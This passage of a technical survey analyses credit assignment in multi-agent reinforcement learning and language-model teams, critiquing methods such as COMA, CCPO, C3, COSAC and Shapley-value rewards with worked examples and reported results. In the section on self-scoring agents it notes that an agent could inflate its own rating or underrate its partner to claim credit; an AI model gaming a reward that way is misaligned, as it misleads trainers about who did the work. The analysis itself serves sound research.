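To see why, they compared the networks' predictions with true values, both for situations the agents had met and for randomly chosen ones. COMA's critic generally had larger errors. The reward network stayed accurate on the predator task, but with more rovers it became less accurate on the random situations. Counterfactuals depend on predictions for unfamiliar situations because they concern actions the agents seldom take. Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates only for teams of three, so the results for larger teams may partly reflect poorly chosen learning rates.

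A problem with Dr.Reinforce in tasks with several steps is that, on average, it credits an action only for its immediate effect. It adds up the difference rewards from the current step onwards, but each later difference reward subtracts what the agent would earn on average under its own policy, so it averages zero whatever state the agent has reached. If an agent opens a door and the team collects a reward one step later whatever the agent then does, opening the door earns no credit.

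The published proof that this method leaves the expected update unchanged omits the effect of an agent's action on later states. Subtracting only the current step's counterfactual from the full return would fix the problem. The flaw may have had little effect in the rover task, where moving towards an uncovered landmark raises the reward immediately.

### Choosing the default action

Any fixed default keeps the reward factored, but a poor one can leave it very noisy. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults in the bar problem with 60 agents: staying at home, attending every night, and an average of the possible choices. The average did well throughout, and staying at home was nearly as good. The default of attending every night did poorly when agents attended only one or two nights, but did about as well as the others when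 they attended six.

The poor default, attending every night, adds noise from other nights to an agent's difference reward. If the agent attends on Monday, its reward depends on how crowded the other six nights are, whereas with a default of staying at home it would depend only on Monday's attendance.

An average isn't always the best baseline for a policy gradient, because policy gradients make larger updates after rare actions. Suppose an agent in the costless game works 90% of the time, its partner works half the time, and the trainer knows the success probabilities. The variance of the update is 0.0005 with idling as the default, 0.012 with the Aristocrat Utility and 0.015 with working as the default. Variance is lowest with idling as the default because the advantage is then zero whenever the agent idles, which is when the update would otherwise be largest.

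### Teammates who would have responded

Difference rewards hold the teammates' actions fixed. That is reasonable when everyone acts at once, but misleading when teammates react.

To show how difference rewards can fail, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer built a version of the bar problem in which each leader had two followers who always attended on the same night as the leader. The difference reward compared the leader's choice with a default but left the followers where they were, a combination that could never occur. Under a joint objective designed to be the worst case, leaders that maximised their difference rewards drove the joint result to its minimum.

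The same can happen in the costly game if agent 2 copies agent 1. Let work cost 0.5, so that the pair earns 0.8 if both work and 0.2 if neither does. If agent 1 works, its difference reward is 0.8 minus the 0.9 the pair would earn if agent 1 idled and agent 2 kept working, which is $-0.1$. Agent 1 therefore learns to idle, agent 2 does the same, and the pair earns 0.2.

A teammate that compensates causes the opposite error. Suppose agent 2 works only when agent 1 idles, and working subtracts 0.5 from the pair's total reward if agent 1 does it but only 0.3 if agent 2 does. The total is 0.9 when agent 1 works and 1.1 when agent 2 does. But the difference reward is calculated with agent 2's idling held fixed. If neither agent worked, the total would be 0.2, so agent 1 gets $+0.7$ for working. Agent 1 is credited with saving a task that agent 2 would have done at a smaller penalty.

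Wolpert and Tumer's general solution sets everything the agent affects to a default, including other agents' responses as well as its own action. If a partner copies the agent or compensates for it, the subtracted term is the result when both agents idle. The reward is factored again, but the subtracted term is now a constant, so most of the noise reduction is lost.

Another solution is to give a shared difference reward to agents that respond to each other. In week 500 of the bar problem, an algorithm began grouping agents by how closely their attendance matched, and it soon raised the joint result to its maximum.

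COMA, by contrast, holds fixed only the actions that teammates take at the same moment. Its critic predicts all future reward under the teammates' current policies, so it can learn that a partner will step in later. The result again depends on the critic's accuracy.

### Passing on a hidden key

An agent's contribution is especially hard to credit when its benefit comes late and only through a partner's actions. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces such a task. Two agents move around a small grid where each has its own door but there is only one key. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both receive another 1 once both doors are open, so the first agent must drop the key after using it. Its partner can't tell whether anyone has held the key before, which makes the drop a hidden gift.

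An agent gains nothing by keeping the key after opening the door, and can earn another reward of 1 by dropping it. An agent that keeps the key is lazy, but it has no incentive to free ride.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms, with ten runs each. After training, all of them opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some learned to open one door and keep the key. COMA and three value-decomposition methods did badly even at opening a single door. COMA's agents sometimes dropped the key, but this didn't get both doors open.

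Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Telling them their own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then did much better than chance. COMA and the two other team methods tested with this information still failed.

The agents' networks had memory, so when the shared reward arrived, an agent that saw its own actions could remember that it had dropped the key. Separate critics may also have helped. Each successful agent had its own critic, while COMA used one for both agents, even though only one agent at a time earned the reward for opening a door. Malenfant and Richards suggest that the shared critic's estimates blurred together rewards and non-rewards from different agents.

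They also report that COMA's counterfactual baseline became unstable before its updates shrank to almost nothing. COMA's advantage approaches zero whenever an agent nearly always takes the same action, even a bad one, so small updates don't mean that it had found a good policy. But the experiment doesn't isolate the baseline as the cause, because COMA also drew on a store of past episodes ten times as large as the plain agents' and may have learned partly from outdated behaviour.

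Even the successful agents varied a lot between runs. A correction based on how the shared reward depends on each agent's own policy made them more consistent, but it requires the trainer to separate the shared reward from the individual rewards.

Malenfant and Richards also gave the plain agents an extra reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening the door, which made them learn faster. Penalising an agent for holding the key after opening its door backfired, because the agents learned to avoid the key altogether.

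## Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

A language model's action is a whole message, so a trainer can't list every alternative to it the way COMA does for a unit in a game, which has only a few possible moves. But the trainer can easily reload a conversation up to some point, change one thing and run the team again.

Three methods estimate counterfactual credit in different ways. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO; Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) removes an agent and checks how its partner does alone. *The Trace Is the State* (C3; Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces one message with another that the same agent could have sent. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of the reward to rollouts the trainer already has, without scoring any alternatives, and uses that model to predict what would have happened,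 including how later agents would have responded.

The costs differ too. For $N$ rollouts by a team of $K$ agents, with $L$ continuations of each message, they are:

| Method | What changes | Extra reward evaluations | Extra text to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO (two agents) | One agent is absent | $N$ | $N$ answers by its partner |
| C3 | One message | $NKL$, or none if the agents share a tree of rollouts | The later agents' messages |
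| COSAC | One message, scored by a fitted model | None | $NKL$ continuations |

With eight rollouts, four agents and four continuations, $NKL$ is 128.

### Removing an agent

CCPO trains a thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a solver, which reads the reasoning and answers. For each problem, the trainer:

1. runs the pair $N$ times (four in the published settings), giving joint rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$;
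2. has the solver answer another $N$ times without the thinker's text, giving solo rewards $S_1,\dots,S_N$;
3. credits the thinker with $\Delta_j = R_j - S_j$;
4. standardises $\Delta_j$ using a running mean and standard deviation from the whole of training, and squeezes the result between $-1$ and 1 with the function tanh;
5. subtracts the group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token the thinker wrote.

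Li and colleagues argue that subtracting the score of the solver's solo answer discourages free riding, because a useless thinker gets 0 instead of 1 when the solver would have succeeded anyway. But their theorem shows that the subtraction doesn't change the expected update, because the solo answer doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote and so acts as a baseline.

Any benefit from the subtraction must therefore come from lower noise. The theorem gives a condition for that, but only in comparison with a team reward that has no baseline at all. GRPO already subtracts a group average, which is a much better baseline than nothing. In the costless game, suppose the solver always works and the thinker works half the time. The thinker's expected update is $+0.05$ in every case below, but the variance differs:

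| Subtracted from the team's result | Variance of the thinker's update |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| The result of one solo answer | 0.09 |
| The average reward | 0.04 |

A solo result is noisy because it is a single success or failure. CCPO also subtracts the group average afterwards, which doesn't repair this. Leaving out the tanh and the standard deviations,

$$\Delta_j-\bar\Delta = (R_j-\bar R)-(S_j-\bar S).$$

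The first bracket is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The solo answers were meant to measure how well the solver does on average without the thinker, but that average has cancelled out. The second bracket is only sampling noise, because every solo answer comes from the same solver on the same problem. Distinguishing working from idling by two standard errors now takes 72 rollouts of each action instead of 30.

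The extra noise is easiest to see when all four joint rollouts succeed, which makes all of GRPO's advantages zero. Under CCPO, the thinker still gets a positive advantage where the paired solo answer happened to fail and a negative one where it succeeded. If both agents always work in the costless game, this happens in about half of all groups.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about removing agents. Removal measures the value of having the agent there at all, so at any given point in a run it shifts the credit of every message the agent might have sent by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The shift varies between points, so it matters only when a trainer compares credit across agents or problems.

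### Where CCPO's gains could come from

Besides subtracting a solo result, CCPO takes other steps that could have an effect, such as applying a tanh. With the averages from the example, the team succeeding rather than failing raises the thinker's shaped reward by 1.06 if the solo answer failed, but only by 0.78 if it succeeded. This gives more weight to problems that the solver can't do alone, where a thinker is most useful. However, the final division by the group's standard deviation undoes this weighting whenever all the solo answers agree.

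The solver's reward is a stronger candidate. It mixes the standardised joint and solo results,

$$r_2 = g\,z_{\text{joint}}+(1-g)\,z_{\text{solo}}, \qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_\Delta/\sigma_\Delta}},$$

where $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the thinker's contribution. In the example $g$ is 0.54, so nearly half of the solver's reward is for answering without help. If the trainer also updates the solver on its solo answers, this changes what the solver learns to do. (If the trainer updates it only on joint answers, the solo part is more noise.)

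A solver that learns to work alone may well score higher, but it also makes the thinker's work matter less. When Li and colleagues blanked out the thinker's text after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with the smallest model, from 53.4% to 52.0% with a Llama model, and from 77.6% to 76.0% with a larger Qwen model. They take these drops as evidence that the pair cooperates. The drops are smaller than the advantage that pairs of the same models had over a single copy before training, which was 15.8, 13.6 and 6.4 points. This suggests that the thinker became less important during training, although the comparison is rough because a single model and a solver with a blank partner may get different instructions.

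The accuracy results are mixed. Against ReMA, the planner-and-reasoner method of Wan and colleagues, CCPO scored higher in 13 of 24 comparisons, lower in 9 and the same in 2. It gained 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500 with all four models tested. It lost on AIME 2024 with all four, but AIME has so few problems that each gap is only one to three answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counterfactual, because ReMA also differs from CCPO in other ways, including its division by the number of turns, and CCPO used twice as many scored answers per problem as its joint rollouts alone would need.

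A closer test uses three voting agents. The trainer removes one agent's answer and recounts the remaining votes, without generating new text. Accuracy on a logic benchmark was 37.0% before training, 43.5% with a shared reward and 45.0% with this credit. The recount depends on the teammates' actual answers in that rollout, so it can remove some of their noise, unlike a separately sampled solo answer.

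The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claims the best performance on both familiar and unfamiliar tests, but its table contradicts this claim. A later version limits the method to the chain of thinker and solver.

### Agents that score themselves

The later version also describes SEPO, which replaces the solo runs with the agents' own opinions. After each rollout, both agents rate themselves and each other. An agent's score is a weighted average of its own rating and its partner's rating of it, and its share $w_i$ is its score divided by the sum of both scores. The trainer subtracts the group's average share and adds the result to a reward of $+1$ for a correct answer, or subtracts it from a reward of $-1$ for a wrong one:

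$$r_i=\begin{cases}+1+\lambda_{\text{credit}}\,(w_i-\bar w_i) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ -1-\lambda_{\text{blame}}\,(w_i-\bar w_i) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

An agent with a large share gets more of the credit for a success and more of the blame for a failure. This needs no extra reward evaluations, but unlike a baseline, it changes what the agents are rewarded for. If training covers the tokens that contain the ratings, an agent can raise its share by overrating itself or underrating its partner. With equal weights on credit and blame, a larger share increases its expected reward whenever the team succeeds more than half the time. An idle agent could do the same to claim credit for its partner's work. The two $\lambda$ weights limit how much it could gain, and if they are small, the reward still depends mostly on whether the answer is correct.

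### Replacing one message

C3 keeps the agent in the team and changes what it wrote. The trainer:

1. freezes the current policies, runs the team and saves everything the agents read and wrote;
2. picks a point where an agent was about to write, and samples $n$ messages from that agent in exactly the same context;
3. reloads the text up to that point, inserts each message in turn, and lets the later agents finish the task $c$ times;
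4. averages the rewards for each message and subtracts the average for the other $n-1$ messages;
5. updates the agent with the resulting advantages.

C3 runs every such alternative through to the final reward, so a planner gets credit for what its teammates do with the plan. AT-GRPO instead scores the alternatives immediately and continues only the best one.

Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is right on average if the saved text contains everything that affects what follows, including tool results, memory and decisions about who acts next. Anything truly random can be redrawn, though this adds noise. The guarantee fails if the agents have changed something outside the text that the trainer can't restore, such as a live website.

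They also tested whether a critic could do the same job with less compute. They trained one on 400 decision points from a two-agent mathematics team, with four alternative messages at each point and four continuations of each message. On new decision points, they ranked the alternatives by average reward over 16 fresh continuations and used this ranking as a reference. C3 with four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16. The critic's correlation was 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap. A critic needs no new rollouts once trained, but one this inaccurate can easily favour the wrong message.

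Running the alternatives removes the critic's errors but not the randomness in the task. In the costless game with a partner that always works, comparing four continuations where the agent works with four where it idles gives an average gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.27, so a small contribution is hard to detect.

Chen and colleagues gave each method eight final rewards per problem during training. In C3, the first agent wrote two plans, and the second wrote four solutions for each plan. C3 could therefore use the same eight rewards to compare both the plans and the solutions. This took 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs would take 16. The drawback is that C3 had only two plans to compare when assigning credit to the first agent.

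| Accuracy (%), five training runs each | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic (MAPPO) | 69.3 | 3.3 | 92.9 |
| Shared group-relative credit (MAGRPO) | 74.5 | 5.3 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 93.4 |

The gain of 8.3 points on MATH500 is well outside the variation between runs, while the differences on the other tests aren't statistically significant. However, these agents could write at most 512 tokens per message. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048, the untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500, and training with C3 improved this to only 89.5%. Much of the 8.3-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within a tight limit.

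With the longer limit, C3 averaged 65.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for the central critic and 63.0% before training. Shared credit reached about 64.0% partway through and then collapsed, ending at 1.9% on MATH500. Each method had only one training run, so the collapse may have been due to chance.

### Predicting what later agents would do

COSAC is for teams that act in a fixed order. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the agents' actions, agent $k$'s credit is

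$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}].$$

The first term is the expected reward given everything up to and including the agent's action, averaged over what later agents do in response. The second also averages over the agent's own possible actions. Deshmukh and colleagues call the reward minus this second term the *Sequential Aristocrat Utility*. Unlike the original Aristocrat Utility, which holds teammates' actions fixed, it lets later agents react. C3 estimates the same quantity by running the alternatives.

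In the earlier example, agent 2 does the job at a smaller cost whenever agent 1 idles. The pair earns 1.1 when this happens and 0.9 when agent 1 works, yet agent 1's difference reward for working was $+0.7$. Sequential credit corrects this by letting teammates react to agent 1's choice. If agent 1 works half the time, its sequential credit is $-0.1$ for working and $+0.1$ for idling.

COSAC estimates these averages without scoring any new outcomes. The trainer:

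1. collects $N$ rollouts, each with one team reward;
2. sorts each agent's outputs into a few categories, such as which answer it chose;
3. fits the reward as a sum of one number per agent, $\hat f(a)=\sum_k\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$, by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large numbers);
4. takes the agents in order and, for each, generates continuations by the later agents, both after its actual output and after fresh outputs from the same agent;
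5. scores both sets with $\hat f$, and uses the difference between their averages to update the agent.

The credit then has two parts: the agent's own contribution compared with its average contribution, and the change it causes in later agents' contributions. Deshmukh and colleagues tried dropping the second part in a simple choice game. This helped learning slightly when agents mostly ignored the agent before them, but made it worse when agents strongly tended to copy that agent.

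COSAC's weak point is the sum in step 3. Its credit depends on a prediction for the agent's own action, so an error in that prediction can change the expected update, as with COMA's critic. Suppose each agent that works has 0.5 deducted from its payoff, the reward is the pair's total payoff, and agent 2 sees what agent 1 did. While both agents still work half the time, the fitted sum gives working a value of $+0.3$ for agent 2, the average of $+0.7$ when agent 1 idles and $-0.1$ when agent 1 works. COSAC then pushes agent 2 to work even after agent 1 has worked, which lowers the total. In other games, the same kind of error could push an agent to idle when it should work.

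Deshmukh and colleagues tested an extreme case, a two-agent XOR game. Each agent picks one of four numbers, and the average reward is 1 if both numbers are odd or both are even, and $-1$ otherwise. Neither agent's number is good or bad by itself, so no sum of separate contributions can describe the reward. They then added a term for every pair of choices. This table shows normalised regret, a measure of how much reward a team misses during training, so lower is better:

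| Normalised regret | Additive game | XOR game |
|---|---|---|
| COSAC, separate terms only | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| COSAC, with terms for pairs | 0.183 | 0.084 |
| Shared credit | 0.215 | 0.104 |
| C3 | 0.460 | 0.274 |

In the XOR game, COSAC without the pair terms did worse than giving both agents the same credit, so a bad model of who contributed what can be worse than none. Adding the pair terms fixed this but made results slightly worse in the additive game, and their number grows quickly with the number of agents and categories.

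### How noise grows with the team

If the shared reward is a sum of $K$ independent, equally variable contributions, an agent's own choices account for only $1/K$ of the reward's variance, and the rest is noise for that agent. Deshmukh and colleagues state that the variance of shared credit is proportional to $K$. This is consistent with measurements by Ben-Gal and Tong, in which subtracting the expected score of the rest of the team helped more in larger teams.

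Another approach updates the agents one after another and reweights the old rollouts to account for each update. The weights multiply, so the noise can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated. COSAC's bounds grow more slowly. One part grows in proportion to the number of agents still to act. The part from sampling continuations grows with the square of that number, but shrinks as more continuations are sampled.

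Deshmukh and colleagues measured the errors directly in a game where they could calculate each agent's true credit. With 16 agents and additive rewards, COSAC's mean squared error was about half of C3's, a thirtieth of shared credit's and a forty-sixth of the reweighting method's. Additive rewards suit COSAC because it fits a sum, which is the right kind of model for them. With four agents and interactions as large as the separate contributions, COSAC's error was 0.92 and C3's was 1.76.

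For C3, Chen and colleagues derive the noise at a single decision point. If $n$ messages share $B_u$ final rewards, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward for a given message, the variance of each advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B_u(n-1)}.$$

The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula, but it matters when a fixed budget $B$ has to cover every agent, because splitting the budget evenly over $K$ decision points gives each one $B_u=B/K$. With a budget of eight and five or more decision points, some agents have no second message to compare.

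A larger budget per agent doesn't solve everything. Chen and colleagues gave the first agent in teams of different lengths the same budget, four messages with four continuations each. They then checked whether half of the continuations ranked the messages in the same order as the other half:

| Length of chain | Variation in the messages' true value | Noise | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
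| 2 agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 3 agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5 agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10 agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise roughly doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, but the differences between the messages shrink by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and nine others act after it, so it hardly matters which restatement it writes. When two agents took two turns each, agreement was 0.46, much higher than in the three-agent chain. The first agent's task and how much the others depend on it therefore matter, as well as the number of steps.

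As in the problem of the competent partner, if teammates can repair almost anything an agent does, accurate credit for its effort is close to zero. Even under a perfect credit scheme, the agent may gradually stop trying, and the team may lose very little as a result.

### From better credit to better teams

More accurate credit improved learning by less than the error figures might suggest. Deshmukh and colleagues trained teams on the choice game with the same number of reward evaluations for every method, averaging over different strengths of interaction and dependence between agents. Lower regret is again better:

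| Normalised regret | 2 agents | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Reweighted rollouts | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

Shared credit works best with two agents. COSAC does better with four or more, though only barely at four, and with ten agents its regret is 18% lower than that of shared credit. Shared credit has much larger errors but gets only slightly worse as the team grows, presumably because those errors average out over many updates.

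The COSAC experiments also included teams of four small language models trained on ten science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each agent saw the earlier agents' reasoning before answering. In one rollout, the correct answer was A, and the agents chose A, D, D and A. Shared credit gave all four the same advantage of $-0.016$. COSAC gave the two correct agents $+0.040$ and $+0.138$, and the two wrong ones $-0.109$ each.

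When the team was rewarded for agreeing on the right answer, its average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with shared credit. When the reward was the fraction of agents that were right, the averages were 0.76 and 0.74, though shared credit was slightly ahead at the end of training. Each run trained and tested a team on the same single question, so these results measure how fast the teams learned, not how well they would do on new questions.

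Most of COSAC's advantage over shared credit in the coding experiment comes from one task. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs together for ten tasks from the MBPP benchmark, and the team's reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. During training, COSAC averaged 0.948 and shared credit averaged 0.867, so COSAC's shortfall from the maximum reward was 61% smaller. Converting degrees to radians accounts for 81% of the gain, and without that task the shortfall is 24% smaller. COSAC learned faster on four tasks, slower on four and equally fast on two, and both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs.

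Deshmukh and colleagues also gave COSAC four times the learning rate, because its advantages were about a quarter as large. If the coding runs used the AdamW optimiser, as the ARC runs did, the optimiser was already compensating for smaller gradients, so the higher learning rate made COSAC's steps up to four times as big. These larger steps could explain some of its speed.

### What counts as an equal budget

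C3 does badly in all of Deshmukh and colleagues' training comparisons but beats shared credit in Chen and colleagues' own comparisons. Both groups gave the methods roughly equal numbers of reward evaluations, so the results probably differ because of how C3 used them.

In the XOR game, Deshmukh and colleagues ran C3's continuations on top of its ordinary rollouts, so each training step needed five times as many rewards, and C3 trained for 12 steps while the other methods trained for 60. On the ARC questions, it started from two rollouts per step instead of eight. Chen and colleagues' tree has no such overhead, because every reward helps to credit both agents. That is easy with two agents, but a full tree with two alternatives for each of ten agents would have 1,024 endings. C3's good results come from short teams, and the number of rewards it needs in longer ones is an obstacle.

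Counting rewards also makes COSAC look better than it should, because language models still have to write its continuations even though they need no scoring. For the ARC runs, Deshmukh and colleagues allotted three hours each to COSAC and C3, and an hour and a half to shared credit. COSAC makes most sense when scoring an outcome takes substantial resources, such as a physical robot or a large model acting as judge. When a program can check the answer with little computation, shared credit could use the same computing time for more rollouts, but none of these comparisons tested that.

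## Dividing credit by the Shapley value

In the costless game, the team succeeds with probability 0.9 when both agents work and 0.1 when neither does. *Leave-one-out credit*, the joint result minus the result with one agent removed, gives each worker 0.2. The two credits add up to only half of the 0.8 gain because each agent could largely cover for the other.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides up the whole gain. Suppose the agents join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement when it joins. The first worker adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.2. The Shapley value is an agent's average credit over every possible order:

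| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 first | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 first | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For a set $N$ of $n$ agents, let $v(S)$ be the result when only the agents in the *coalition* $S$ take part. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\big[v(B_o\cup\{i\})-v(B_o)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders of joining, and $B_o$ is the coalition of agents that join before agent $i$ in order $o$. In the example, an absent agent counts as idling.

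This is the only rule that meets four conditions, called axioms:

- *Efficiency:* the credits add up to the whole gain, $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- *Symmetry:* agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- *Null player:* an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- *Linearity:* if the result is the sum of two parts, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts.

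An idler is a null player, so it gets 0, and a worker beside it gets 0.6. Efficiency holds because each agent's improvement is measured from the result the previous one left, so the improvements in any single order add up to the whole gain. Averaging over orders doesn't change that total.

### How the shares can reward redundant work

Efficiency describes what all the agents get for one outcome, but whether a reward is factored depends on how one agent's reward changes when it changes its action. An agent that switches from idling to working while its partner is working raises the chance of success by 0.2, but its Shapley share rises by 0.4.

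The Shapley value helps in the costless game because a larger reward is easier to detect. Suppose the trainer estimates a worker's share by running each of the four combinations of working and idling once. The estimate averages 0.4 with a variance of 0.15, while an idler's share is always zero. Four such estimates, which use 16 outcomes in total, are enough to separate working from idling by two standard errors. With team reward, the same agent needs 30 rollouts of each action.

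In a costly game, the inflated share can make an agent work when it should idle. Suppose that work costs each agent 0.3 and that a success counts only once for the designer, however many agents took part. One worker is then worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ and two are worth $0.9-0.6=0.3$, so the designer is better off if the second agent idles. But that agent's share of 0.4 exceeds its cost of 0.3, so it gains 0.1 by working. The same conflict arises at any cost between 0.2 and 0.4.

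Including the costs in $v$ doesn't help. The net value is 0.1 with no workers, 0.4 with one and 0.3 with two, so a worker adds 0.3 if it joins first and $-0.1$ if it joins second. The average of the two is still $+0.1$, because the Shapley value is linear. When the second worker joins, its reward rises by 0.1 while the net value falls by 0.1, so the share isn't factored even with respect to the function it comes from. Leave-one-out credit would be $-0.1$, which is the right signal.

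(If a success is worth 1 to each agent, as in the original costly game, a second worker adds 0.4 to the pair's total before costs. The share of 0.4 then gives the right incentive, but only by coincidence.)

The Shapley value can reward free riding because of its efficiency property, which requires the agents' credits to add up to the team's whole gain. When agents can stand in for each other, the amounts each one adds to the rest of the team sum to less than that gain, so at least one agent must get more credit than it adds. Training doesn't require credits to add up to the whole gain, though a firm dividing real money may need its payments to.

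Shapley shares add up to the total reward, which is useful when they all go to the same agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides a reward among one agent's successive actions and proves that the best policy stays the same. The agent maximises the total, so the way it is divided among the actions doesn't affect the final result.

### Paying for a second copy

*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley shares to a language model that writes several suggestions at once. The user's reward is the value of the best suggestion. Ordinary GRPO gives every suggestion that reward, including the bad ones. ShapE-GRPO gives each suggestion its Shapley share, multiplied by the number of suggestions to keep the scale similar. If $m$ suggestions are correct, each of them gets $1/m$ of the reward before scaling, and the wrong ones get nothing.

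The shares are easy to compute exactly here, because a coalition's value depends only on its best member. For suggestions rated 5, 4 and 3, the shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The method did better than GRPO at summarising, suggesting code and recommending films.

However, the second and third suggestions get credit even though the set would have scored 5 without them. Ai and colleagues introduce their method with a request for weekend trips near Seattle, where three national parks appeal to the same people and a factory tour would reach others. Suppose one park suits 60% of users, a second park suits the same 60%, and the tour suits a different 25%. The two parks would split the credit for the users they suit, so the second park would earn 0.30, while the tour would earn 0.25. Training would favour the second park over the tour, although the park satisfies nobody new and the tour would raise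 the proportion of satisfied users from 60% to 85%.

Ai and colleagues also prove that, for suggestions of equal length, the advantages in a response add up to the same total as under GRPO. They take this to mean that the method adds no bias. But each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different token, so the expected update can change even when the total doesn't.

### Too many coalitions

A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ coalitions, so ten agents have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. In most tasks, finding each coalition's value requires another run. The usual shortcut is to sample a few random orders in which agents join the team and average each agent's contributions over them.

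In *Shapley Q-value*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict what an agent adds to a coalition. The network receives the actions of the coalition's members, with zeros in place of everyone else's. An agent's share is the average prediction over a few random coalitions, or just one in most of the tests. Training adjusts the network so that the agents' shares add up to the team's reward. This constrains only the sum, so the network could fit the team's reward well and still divide it wrongly.

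The method's theoretical guarantee requires separate groups to achieve at least as much together as they do apart. The running example fails this condition because two workers gain 0.6 each when alone but only 0.8 in total when together. The argument also assumes that the team's total is highest when each agent maximises its own share. In the costly game above, agents that maximise their own shares reach a net value of 0.3 when 0.4 is available. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may not meet the condition.

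The method's results were good, but the margins were small. In a simulated traffic junction where cars had to avoid collisions, it succeeded in 87.0% of episodes on the hardest version, compared with 85.3% for COMA, and was slightly behind another method on the easiest. When three predators chased a prey, the correlation between a predator's credit and its closeness to the prey was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for COMA. Closeness is a reasonable but imperfect sign of contribution, because the team's reward depended on the nearest predator.

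Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an ordinary critic for joint actions instead. They removed agents by replacing those agents' actions with a default vector of zeros and taking the critic's new prediction, sampling five coalitions per agent at each step. They note that sampling slightly breaks efficiency and symmetry. The default may be a more serious risk, because if no real action looks like a vector of zeros, the critic has to predict results for inputs it was never trained on.

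In StarCraft II, this method won 90% of battles in one difficult scenario, where the best alternative won 80%, and 20% in a harder one, where the best alternative won 5%. In a third scenario it won only 60%, while a value-decomposition method won 90%. The 2019 method won at most 2% in any of these scenarios. Li and colleagues tested the effect of averaging over coalitions only in the three easiest scenarios, where it helped in two and lost its advantage in the third, so it is unclear whether averaging explains the gains in the difficult ones.

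*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis on this line of work, describes the 2019 method as heuristic. *SHAQ* (2021), the follow-up to that method, formally defined the Shapley value for tasks with many steps and showed that, at the optimum, no agent has an incentive to leave the full team. This does not show that agents have an incentive to work, since a free rider usually has no incentive to leave either.

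### A task where exact shares need no reruns

Some tasks make coalitions easy to score. In one experiment from *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, small language models searched a shared collection of documents for pairs of contradictory statements. The team's answer was the combined list of its members' claims. The trainer valued each coalition by scoring only the claims its members had made, so a team of four needed 16 scores and no new text from the models.

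The score was F1, which combines *precision* (the proportion of claims that are true) and *recall* (the proportion of true contradictions found). A quarter of each agent's reward was the team's score and the rest came from its Shapley share, after half of any positive share had gone to teammates whose messages the agent cited. These are the results on new problems after 40 training steps:

| Percent | Recall, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents |
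|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Shapley shares | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 20.1 |

The loss of precision under team reward is less alarming than it looks because F1 itself encourages guessing when a team is doing badly. The paper proves that adding a claim raises the expected F1 if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current F1. For the untrained team of four, that threshold is only about 5%.

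The F1 scores are better evidence of a learning problem. With eight agents, training directly on the team's F1 lowered that score, so the agents failed to learn what they were rewarded for. Training on Shapley shares avoided the decline but improved on the untrained team by only 0.6 points.

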